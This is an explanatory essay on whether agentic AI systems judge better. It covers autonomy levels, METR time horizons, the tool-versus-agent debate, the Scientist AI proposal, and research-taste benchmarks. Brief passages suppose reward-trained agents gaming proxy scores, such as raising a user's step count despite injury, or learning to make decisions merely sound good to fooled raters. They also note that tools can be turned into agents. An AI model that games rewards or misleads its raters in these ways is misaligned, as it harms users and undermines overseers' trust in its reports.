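# Does greater agency improve judgement in AI systems?

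## What do agency, execution skill and judgement mean?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running programs or placing orders. It uses the results of each action to choose the next. Companies began to market agents built on large language models in late 2024 (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, 2025). Since then, these agents have become far better at finishing the work people give them.

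An agent can carry out a task well even when the task was a poor choice. It might write a flawless program that nobody needed, or run a careful experiment on a question that others have already answered. It is hard to say whether systems that act more capably also choose better, partly because the main terms have no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no standard definition of "agent". Even leading companies define it differently. OpenAI emphasizes independence from the user, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tools.

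### From language model to agent

By itself, a language model only takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, developers place the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop. Tools are outside resources such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a browser. When the model writes a request for a tool in the agreed format, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or text.

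Suppose an agent has to write a script that converts data files from one format to another, with only a few examples to show the conversion rules. The agent opens the examples, writes a first script, runs it, reads the error message, corrects the script and runs it again. A chatbot could have written any one of these steps, but by repeating them the agent can end up with a working script even if its first guess was wrong.

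Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of this process the model controls. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's output. At the next level, the output determines which branch of the program runs, and at the level above that, which function runs and with what inputs. In a multi-step agent, the model also controls the loop, including whether to continue. At the top level, the model writes and executes new code.

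Tools partly make up for weaknesses in the model. *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert), a report on an Oxford symposium, gives the examples of a search engine to reduce invented facts and a code interpreter to support reasoning. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that the same model's profile as an agent may vary hugely with its environment and tools. An agent's test result therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold.

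Developers also train models to act, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can quickly check success, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation reaches the known answer. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon measure described below, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed that anything a computer can grade can serve as a training environment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the method does not apply easily to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is too ill-defined or too slow to confirm.

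### Agency, autonomy and tool use

Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. Autonomy is how much a system may do without a person's approval. People grant autonomy and can take it back, so it is not an ability of the system. Tool use is calling outside resources during the work.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use two examples to show that an agent's level of agency can differ from its level of autonomy. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy.

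"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its running example keeps the model, tools and request the same at each level. A user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the work and decides which sources to trust, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand. When the user is only an approver, the agent chooses the datasets and analysis, and asks the user mainly for passwords and sign-offs. The model is equally capable in both cases. In the second, it makes choices that the user made in the first, but this greater autonomy doesn't show whether it makes them well.

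Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, built a similar distinction into a procedure for ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a scale of five capability levels, and this rating sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then ask how much damage an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it. From this they set the level of autonomy the agent may exercise, which is often below the ceiling, much as an employee who could do a job alone may still need a signature. On the permission scale, people supervise the work at level three and set goals and constraints at level four. The agent chooses the goals only at level five, where people set only general policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at level three or below.

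*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five user roles, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's earlier ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Many authors nevertheless treat autonomy as part of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list it as one of four dimensions of agency, with efficacy (how far a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Mitchell and colleagues describe systems as more or less "autonomous (or agentic)". *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses the two words almost interchangeably, explaining that autonomy is the only part of agency its experiments vary.

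The overlap is harmless for many purposes, but it causes trouble when the subject is decision-making, because a system then counts as more agentic when a company removes an approval step, even if its abilities haven't changed. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) avoids part of this problem by dividing agency into seven capacities. It lists decision-making (selecting behaviour by its expected value or some other criterion) separately from planning, learning and autonomy, so a system can score high on one capacity and low on another.

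Access to a tool also differs from skill in using it. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index to measure this skill. It gives an agent +1 for making the best use of a tool, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities.

### Execution skill, judgement and decision quality

Execution skill is the ability to carry out a task when the goal and the test of success are given. Judgement is the ability to choose well when no quick test shows the right answer. It covers deciding which goal to pursue, which design to adopt, which evidence to trust and when to stop.

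Strategic judgement concerns the choice of goal, such as whether a company should enter a market or whether a research question deserves six months of work. Technical judgement concerns the design or method once the goal is settled, such as how to structure a database so that others can maintain it, or which control group an experiment needs. This division roughly follows the levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take from work on planning: strategic for broad goals, tactical for intermediate subgoals and operational for sequences of actions. In research the two kinds of judgement often overlap, and scientists use the term "research taste" for judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing or believing.

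For now, people supply most of the goals. Chai and Railton observe that current systems are free mainly to form subgoals and carry out plans. Open-ended instructions, such as "improve our website", still require strategic judgement.

Judgement is difficult to score because results are a poor guide to it. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could have known at the time. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published experiments in which people rated other people's decisions. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. In some versions the patient recovers, and in others he dies. The risk was the same in both, and the raters knew it, yet they rated the decision as better when the patient lived. Researchers call this tendency outcome bias.

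Assessing AI agents by results alone risks the same error. An agent that releases new software without testing it has decided badly, even if the software works. Dropping a project after a cheap trial gives poor results may be a good decision, even if a rival later succeeds with the same idea. Repetition helps, because luck evens out over thousands of short tasks with clear results. It helps much less with a business strategy or a research programme, where there may be only one result, years later. Evaluators then have to judge the choice by the information available at the time, which usually means relying on experts who may disagree.

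### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress in agents is the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a second to about 30 hours of human work. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock. A data-conversion script like the one described above took people 56 minutes. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures. In simplified form:

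P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks grow longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons at an 80% success rate were roughly a fifth as long in the original study. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that bear on AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

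The figure is easy to misread because it gives the time a human needs for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. It is also imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The trend across models is more reliable than any one model's score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

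The tasks are the main limit on what can be learned about judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can evaluate. Someone else has already decided that the work is worth doing and what counts as done. The tasks do require some technical judgement, since an agent that chooses a hopeless design will fail a long task, but this judgement affects the score only as far as the automatic scoring detects it. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when scored holistically. Kwa and colleagues also found lower success on "messier" tasks, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources, although performance on these improved at a similar rate to performance on less messy tasks.

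### Why one score cannot separate the two skills

In an invented example, two agents work on open-ended projects. To succeed, an agent must pick the right direction and then carry it out. Its success rate is the probability that it picks the right direction multiplied by the probability that it then carries it out, so the success rate alone is not enough to determine either one.

| | Picks the right direction | Executes what it picks | Success rate | Success rate with execution at 99% |
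|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Agent B | 80% | 70% | 56% | 79.2% |

Agent A executes better than agent B but has worse judgement. If developers raise execution to 99% for both, A's success rate rises by two percentage points and B's by more than 23. Better execution can never raise A's success rate above 50%, because half of its projects were wrong from the start.

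An evaluator cannot tell from the 56% alone which kind of agent B is. An agent that picked correctly 70% of the time and executed successfully 80% of the time would reach the same figure, and so would one that always picked correctly and executed successfully 56% of the time. To separate the two skills, the evaluator needs a second measurement. They could give the agent a sound direction and see how often it succeeds, which measures execution alone, or score its choice of direction before any work begins.

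An ordinary benchmark uses only the former method, because it supplies the goal. A scores 95% on such a test and B scores 70%, so A looks clearly better, although B succeeds more often when both must choose their own direction. In real projects, a wrong direction sometimes succeeds, an agent may notice its mistake halfway, and it may prefer directions that it finds easy to execute. These complications change the numbers, but it is still impossible to work out both skills from one score.

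### Three claims about agency and judgement

People who expect more capable agents to have better judgement may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The correlation claim is that models that act well also judge well. Researchers can test it by measuring many models on both and comparing the rankings. A strong correlation would help a buyer who has only execution scores estimate a model's judgement. It would not show that acting improves judgement, because larger models with better training data may do better at both.

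The tools claim is that the same model makes better decisions with tools and freedom than without them. Testing this requires running the model in both conditions, with separate trials for tools and freedom, because a search engine provides new information whereas more freedom only removes a person's check. Tools also raise the standard for a good decision. A model with no internet access can't be blamed for missing a published result, but an agent that could have looked it up and didn't has shown poor judgement.

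The training claim is that training a model to act improves its judgement. The cleanest test is to compare a model before and after such training on the same decisions, with the same tools or with none. Outsiders can seldom run this test because developers usually release only the finished model. Chai and Railton offer a reason to expect an effect. They argue that an agent learns by acting, because it can correct its picture of the world whenever an outcome differs from what it expected.

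Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, a search engine might help every model choose better suppliers, even if a year of reinforcement learning on programming tasks did not change which suppliers they chose.

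## Why might acting make a system judge better, and why might it not?

The debate over whether a system must act in order to think well predates today's agents and began as a question about safety. An AI that only gives advice can do less damage than one that carries out its own plans. If the adviser could be just as intelligent, developers would have less reason to build the riskier kind. Most people in this debate therefore write about intelligence in general, but their arguments are relevant to judgement because they concern how a system comes to know which option is better.

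### Advice without action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought it had neglected the difference between "tool AI" and "agent AI". A tool AI is a system that people use as a tool, whether or not it uses tools itself. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which starts with the example of Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, ignore it or change the settings.

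Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximize a chosen measure, given the data they have. A tool then explains the result to the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. If a programmer can separate these steps, the system chooses before it acts, so carrying out the action cannot improve the choice.

This is convincing for a single decision with fixed data, but it doesn't explain how the system became good at scoring options. No planner can score every possible plan, so it also has to decide which ones to examine. Karnofsky quotes a similar, earlier reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because it must plan what to learn and search a vast space of possible answers. Karnofsky found this vague and answered that ordinary software already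 solves hard problems while remaining a tool.

Karnofsky suggested that a tool lacking information could recommend what data to collect and explain why. People could then let it collect more by itself as it proved reliable, one subject area at a time. The system would still choose its evidence, although people would keep the right to approve the collection. His argument therefore supports low autonomy more strongly than it supports the claim that a system can judge well without making choices along the way.

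Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* extended the case from single programs to whole economies. Drexler proposed that many specialised AI services, each with a bounded task, could together supply the abilities that people expect from one general agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, who disagrees, summarises the report as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement in which Drexler takes it for granted that concerns about agents are important. Under his model, a company could build a specialised adviser for choosing experiments, for example, but somebody would still have to decide which services to use and what to ask of them.

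### Choosing what to learn

Branwen's essay, whose examples come mostly from 2010s neural networks, makes two arguments for agents. The economic one is that people want results more than advice, and that waiting for a person slows everything down. If human approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the pace.

The other argument concerns intelligence. Branwen claims that the methods that teach a system to act also let it choose what to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run, so an agent should end up better than a tool even at answering questions. Neural networks already make such choices. During a calculation, a network can focus on the relevant parts of its input and spend longer on hard problems. During training, it can practise on the examples it finds most difficult. It can also run experiments in the outside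 world, using each result to choose the next experiment.

A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose a material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing temperatures at random would take on the order of a thousand tests, while always testing the midpoint of the remaining range would take about ten. Branwen cites theoretical results with the same pattern, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

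Few real problems divide so neatly, and Branwen accepts that a more flexible system uses some of its data to learn how to make these extra choices. Someone on Karnofsky's side could also reply that the saving comes from choosing the right temperatures, and that a tool could print each of the ten for a technician to try, with little burden. But many skills take far more attempts than people could approve. A robot arm learning to grip objects must try a movement, improve on its best attempt and try again, and a collection of random movements might not contain any successful grips.

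Agents also meet situations that experts avoid. A Go program that learns only from human games can respond badly to a strategy so poor that no human would have played it. Branwen expects the same weakness in any system that learns only from expert records, because experts seldom make the worst mistakes, so their records contain few examples of how to handle them. This part of the argument is the most relevant to judgement, because judging well includes recognising a bad plan that looks unfamiliar.

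Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. The agent can always choose only to answer questions, which makes it a tool, and it can do better where acting helps. He says the proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when to stop acting and to look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

### When a test is worth its cost

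The condition that an agent must know when to stop is harder to meet than it looks. In an invented example, an agent must choose between two projects, one worth 100 and the other worth 0. Each is equally likely to be the good one, so an agent that chooses without further information earns 50 on average.

Before choosing, it can pay 10 for a test, such as a small trial or a search of the literature. The test contains real evidence, but the agent has to interpret it. If q is the probability that the agent reads the test correctly, its average result is:

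100q − 10

| Chance of reading the test correctly | Average result with the test | Gain or loss against choosing blind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | −10 |
| 55% | 45 | −5 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 |
| 80% | 70 | +20 |
| 100% | 90 | +40 |

An agent that reads the test correctly 80% of the time gains 20, while one that reads it correctly 55% of the time loses 5 at the same price. Tools therefore help only a system that weighs evidence well enough, which in this example means reading the test correctly more than 60% of the time.

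The weaker agent could avoid its loss by declining the test, but only if it knows how poorly it reads the evidence. If it believes it is right 80% of the time, it will keep paying for tests and losing. Branwen's proof therefore assumes some of the judgement that acting is supposed to produce. Experience could supply that judgement, provided the agent later finds out which project was the good one. Otherwise, it cannot correct its confidence.

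The value of a test also depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose the agent can pick the better project 75% of the time without the test, which earns it 75. If it reads the test correctly 80% of the time, the test is more reliable than its first opinion, so it should follow the test whenever the two disagree. It will then be right 80% of the time but earn only 70 after paying for the test. A system that already judges well may therefore gain less from a tool than one that starts out ignorant but reads results accurately.

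Whether a test is worth running also depends on its price. If it were free, even the agent that reads it correctly 55% of the time would gain 5. Web searches and short programs cost little, which favours agents, but a long series of them takes time and can fill the model's context with misleading material.

### Learning from consequences

The argument so far has been about gathering evidence for a decision, but Silver and Sutton (2025) focus on training. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that systems which learn mainly from human text and human ratings cannot go far beyond what people already know.

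Silver and Sutton mainly criticise what they call human prejudgement. In much current training, an expert scores a model's proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences. The model learns what the expert approves of, so it cannot discover a better strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton would replace these scores with "grounded" rewards, which come from the results of the action. A person can still provide such rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tasted good, rather than predicting its taste from the recipe.

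"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses history to illustrate the danger of relying on human opinion. A system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An AI that cannot test ideas this way would repeat the accepted errors of its time.

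This is the best argument that acting could improve judgement as well as execution, because it explains how a system might disagree with experts and be right. But the successes Silver and Sutton cite come from areas with unusually clear feedback. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, began with about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Earlier systems of this kind mastered board games and video games, where the rules define a win. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that those systems did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

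Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide the reward. If a user asks to become fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into one score, then adjust the combination when the user reports being satisfied or unhappy. An agent that learns continuously for months or years could connect early choices with later results. But a person or a network must select the measurements that represent fitness, and an agent could raise the step count and lower the resting heart rate of a user who is developing an injury. The user's complaints might eventually correct the score, but Silver and Sutton concede that perfect alignment with what people want is not guaranteed.

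They also point out that no one can complete the trials of a new drug overnight, however good the AI that designed it. They think this might limit how fast AI could improve itself. For the same reason, a system will learn slowly from experience in any field where results take years.

### Understanding without preferences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops Karnofsky's side of the debate into a research plan. It divides agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome in the world to another). The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, have no goals and do little except estimate probabilities.

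The design has two components. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The system never commits itself to one theory. It gives each a weight by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first term on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second halves with each extra bit needed to state the theory, so it favours simple theories. To answer a question, the system takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. If two equally weighted theories give a bridge design a 10% and a 90% chance of failing, the answer is 50%. Bengio and colleagues warn that ordinary training can produce a system that settles on either theory and gives its prediction with unjustified confidence.

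They answer Branwen directly by describing how the system would choose experiments. It would look for those whose results are likely to remove the most uncertainty about which theory is true. It would learn to identify these by practising on simulations, in which it picks a candidate experiment and a plausible theory, then generates the result the theory predicts. People would then run or simulate the chosen experiments and return the data. The system would thus benefit from well-chosen evidence without pursuing a goal in the outside world.

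Both sides cite the game of Go as evidence. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen credits the improvement to agency, since the program could explore positions that no human game contained. Bengio and colleagues credit it to a good world model. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, so the program could generate unlimited practice games from them without interacting with the outside world.

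Both explanations fit what happened, but they imply different results in a field such as business or medicine, where nobody can write down the rules and the system must first learn how the world works. Bengio and colleagues argue that learning how the world works takes much less real data than learning to answer every question directly. They also admit that the approach has generally done less well when the system must learn its model of the world, and that researchers have tried the necessary methods only on small, specialised theories.

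Later work has strengthened the argument for safety more than the argument for ability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions about the training process hold. It does not show that the predictor would choose experiments or strategies as well as an agent could.

Even a perfect Scientist AI would supply only part of a decision, because in standard decision theory a choice combines beliefs about what will happen with preferences among the outcomes. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the 2026 proof, makes separating understanding from preference its design principle. The system could estimate that one research programme has a 30% chance of curing a rare disease and another a 5% chance of curing a common one, but a person would have to decide which matters more. Reducing uncertainty is also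 an incomplete guide to research, because an experiment can answer an unimportant question.

People could easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could repeatedly ask it what to do next to reach a goal, carry out each answer and feed back the results. Scaffolds around today's language models work in a similar way. *Tools want to become agents* makes the related point that a tool looking for the best plan may find that the plan is to use the tool itself as an agent. This is a serious weakness for safety, but it somewhat supports the view that judgement is separable from agency, since the agent's good choices would come from a predictor that was already good before anyone put it in a loop.

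Agency and judgement could also be split between two systems that work together. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and a separate predictor forecasts the likely consequences.

### What checkable rewards teach

Companies now train agents mainly by rewarding success on verifiable tasks, which none of these proposals describes exactly. Whether this training improves judgement depends on whether better choices earn higher scores.

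Suppose a model has several options at some point in a task. In simplified form, reinforcement learning changes its preference for option a as follows:

change in preference for a ∝ P(a) × (average score after choosing a − average score overall)

P(a) is how often the model currently chooses a. A difference between options that never reaches the score has no effect.

A programming agent might choose a clean database design half the time and a tangled one the other half. If programs with either design pass their tests 90% of the time, training won't teach the agent to prefer the clean design, even though it would save the program's owners months of work later. If the tangled design is quicker to write and passes 92% of the time, training will favour it. But if the developers add a second stage in which the agent must extend its own program, and the pass rates become 90% for the clean design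 and 60% for the tangled one, the same training method will teach the agent to choose the clean design. Training can greatly improve technical judgement that affects the score, and developers can broaden what the score covers.

Some consequences are harder to include in the score. A shortcut that destroys data once in a thousand uses has about a 90% chance of causing no trouble in a hundred attempts, so it will probably look harmless in training. Slow outcomes provide few lessons. A conventional statistical test would need nearly 400 attempts at each of two kinds of project to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one. An agent can make that many attempts at a short programming task in a day. If each attempt is a six-month research project, the developers must pay for almost 800 projects and wait half a year for the first result. Even then, each project gets one final score for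 hundreds of choices, so training rewards a successful project's mistakes along with its good decisions.

When people disagree about what counts as a good result, developers can ask experts or another model to grade the work. This brings back the ceiling Silver and Sutton describe. Branwen notes that human raters also fall easily for fluent but wrong text, especially when checking it would take research or knowledge they don't have. A model rewarded by such raters may learn to make its decisions sound good.

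Progress so far is consistent with this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. These three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. But over the same months, companies also gave models more computing time to think, so we can't tell from this pattern how much reinforcement learning contributed. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration even though it is also scored automatically. This suggests that the gains may not extend to every checkable task.

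The main reason to expect more from this training is that the habits it teaches may help with decisions that no computer can score. An agent that succeeds on long tasks has to notice when a plan is failing, look for evidence that it is wrong and distrust unreliable sources. Silver and Sutton draw on a broader version of this idea, that pursuing even one simple reward in a complex environment may require a wide variety of skills. The idea is most plausible for long and varied training tasks. Running a company for profit over ten years would require much more judgement, about staff, products and rivals, than fixing a small program in an hour.

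Both camps expect training on outcomes to make models more like agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and the Scientist AI paper treats this as a risk. A more driven model would persist longer with whatever it is doing, which could make the outcome worse if the project was badly chosen.

### What each view predicts

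A correlation between acting well and judging well would not settle whether acting improves judgement. Branwen would expect the correlation because acting teaches a system about the world. Karnofsky or Bengio could also expect it, because a better predictor makes a better adviser and, once someone puts it in a loop that lets it act, a better agent.

Experiments with tools are more informative. If Branwen is right, a model that picks its own searches and tests should make better decisions than the same model following a fixed plan with an equal budget, and the gap should widen on harder problems. Researchers could then give the first model's evidence to a fresh copy that takes no actions. If the copy decides equally well, the benefit came from the information. The example of the two projects is also a reason to report each model's results separately, because a tool that helps models that interpret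 evidence well and harms those that interpret it poorly could appear to have no effect on average.

Silver and Sutton's view implies that models which learn from the consequences of their own actions will overtake those which learn from expert ratings, including on choices that experts misjudge. Separability implies that a model could reach the same standard without acting, by learning to predict the results of other people's decisions. The account of checkable rewards implies that judgement will improve quickly on choices that affect a score available soon afterwards, improve slowly elsewhere, and decline somewhat where a poor choice passes the check more easily than a good one. It would count against this account if reinforcement learning on programming tasks improved a model's choice of research questions or business strategies as quickly as it improved the model's code.

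## Can AI systems tell good research ideas from weak ones?

Researchers can test a model's judgement separately from its ability to carry out the work by asking it only to make a choice. The model might compare two research proposals, predict which of two methods will work better or suggest the next step in an investigation.

Many of these tests measure research taste, either strategic (choosing the problem), tactical (choosing experiments and methods) or a mix of the two.

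Testers also need to know which choice was right. Some rely on experts' opinions, some on which journal published a paper, and others on experimental results. Experts can give an opinion immediately but may be wrong. Results are more objective but exist only for ideas that somebody has tried.

### Agreement with experienced researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Like LMCA, a benchmark of conceptual arguments, it treats experts' opinions as the right answers.

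The study team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read these and wrote questions that could have motivated them, such as why a model that resists attacks in tests is still vulnerable to new ones in use. The team added some questions of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question and graded them to narrow each set to 20. An AI agent, with some human feedback, picked the final three for each question, favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. This produced 135 proposals for 45 questions.

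Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, preferences that researchers held with strong confidence matched those of the other pair 68% of the time. Averaging two partners' first scores gave 57%, so the conversations did more than cancel out random errors. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. More often, they expected different results from a technique (23%) or gave different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty (21%).

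For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, a figure Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of human performance.

The 19 models scored 52% on average. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored highest, at 60%. Opus 5 scored 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, both close to chance, although they were among the leading models on general agentic benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%.

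Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of pairs in which they answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often chose the proposal that answered it better. When the question was hidden, the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Some of the models' errors therefore came from applying the wrong criterion, although there were only 18 same-question pairs.

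### What 92 pairs can show

A score on 92 pairs is imprecise. If p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.6 and n = 92, the margin is 0.10, so Fable 5's true accuracy could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. Halving the margin would require about 370 pairs. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

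Testing many models makes the top score less impressive. If 19 models guessed independently, the luckiest would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's 69% on pairs from different questions is harder to explain by luck, as is its improvement from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. But these are only two of the many comparisons in the paper.

The wording of the task also matters. In the main test, each model had to predict which proposal a particular researcher preferred. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, Fable 5's stayed at 60% and Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. So the main test doesn't show that Opus 5 judges research worse than Fable 5.

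TASTE is also a deliberately difficult sample, because Opus 4.6 had already discarded the proposals it rated lowest. The remaining pairs therefore probably contain many quality differences that a similar model would miss. A model could still help remove obviously weak ideas.

Agreement with experts shows whether a model could replace their feedback, but not whether the proposals would have led to useful research, because nobody carried them out. If the experts' answers correctly identified the better project 75% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with them only 75% of the time and appear slightly worse than the human researchers. The results in TASTE also depend heavily on individual opinions, since one researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs.

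Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important or easier to complete. The models' ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences fairly well, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. But the models gave novelty little weight in their own choices, which mainly followed their ratings of importance, and those ratings hardly predicted the researchers' preferences.

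### Do experts recognise good ideas?

Experts' opinions of untested ideas can be a poor guide to how the research turns out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas about language models. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project. Expert reviewers then scored the finished work without knowing where each idea came from, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with earlier reviews of the ideas alone.

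| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |

Reviewers initially scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas, but the AI ideas' scores fell far more after people carried them out. This larger fall was statistically significant on all four measures that both sets of reviews used. The AI ideas finished below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

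For most measures, the scores before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated. Among the AI ideas, those that reviewers had found more exciting tended to become less exciting projects.

TASTE has this problem too, because it relies on opinions of untested proposals. Discussion made its researchers more consistent and probably removed some simple mistakes, but it is unknown whether they became better at identifying successful research.

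### Predicting which method will work

Checking predictions against experimental results avoids some of these problems. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two methods for making a language model break its safety rules. The task was to predict, from descriptions without any results, which method would do better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

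They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a system for finding and summarising earlier papers. It was correct on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one method that appeared after the model's training data ended. Without this training, the same model had scored about 52%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better than 52%.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than guessing, but random guessing would be right on only 25% of pairs under their scoring. They asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted the model's prediction as wrong unless it picked the better method both times. A model scoring 52% may therefore have some ability to predict which methods work but apply it inconsistently, and training may have improved scores partly by making the answers more consistent.

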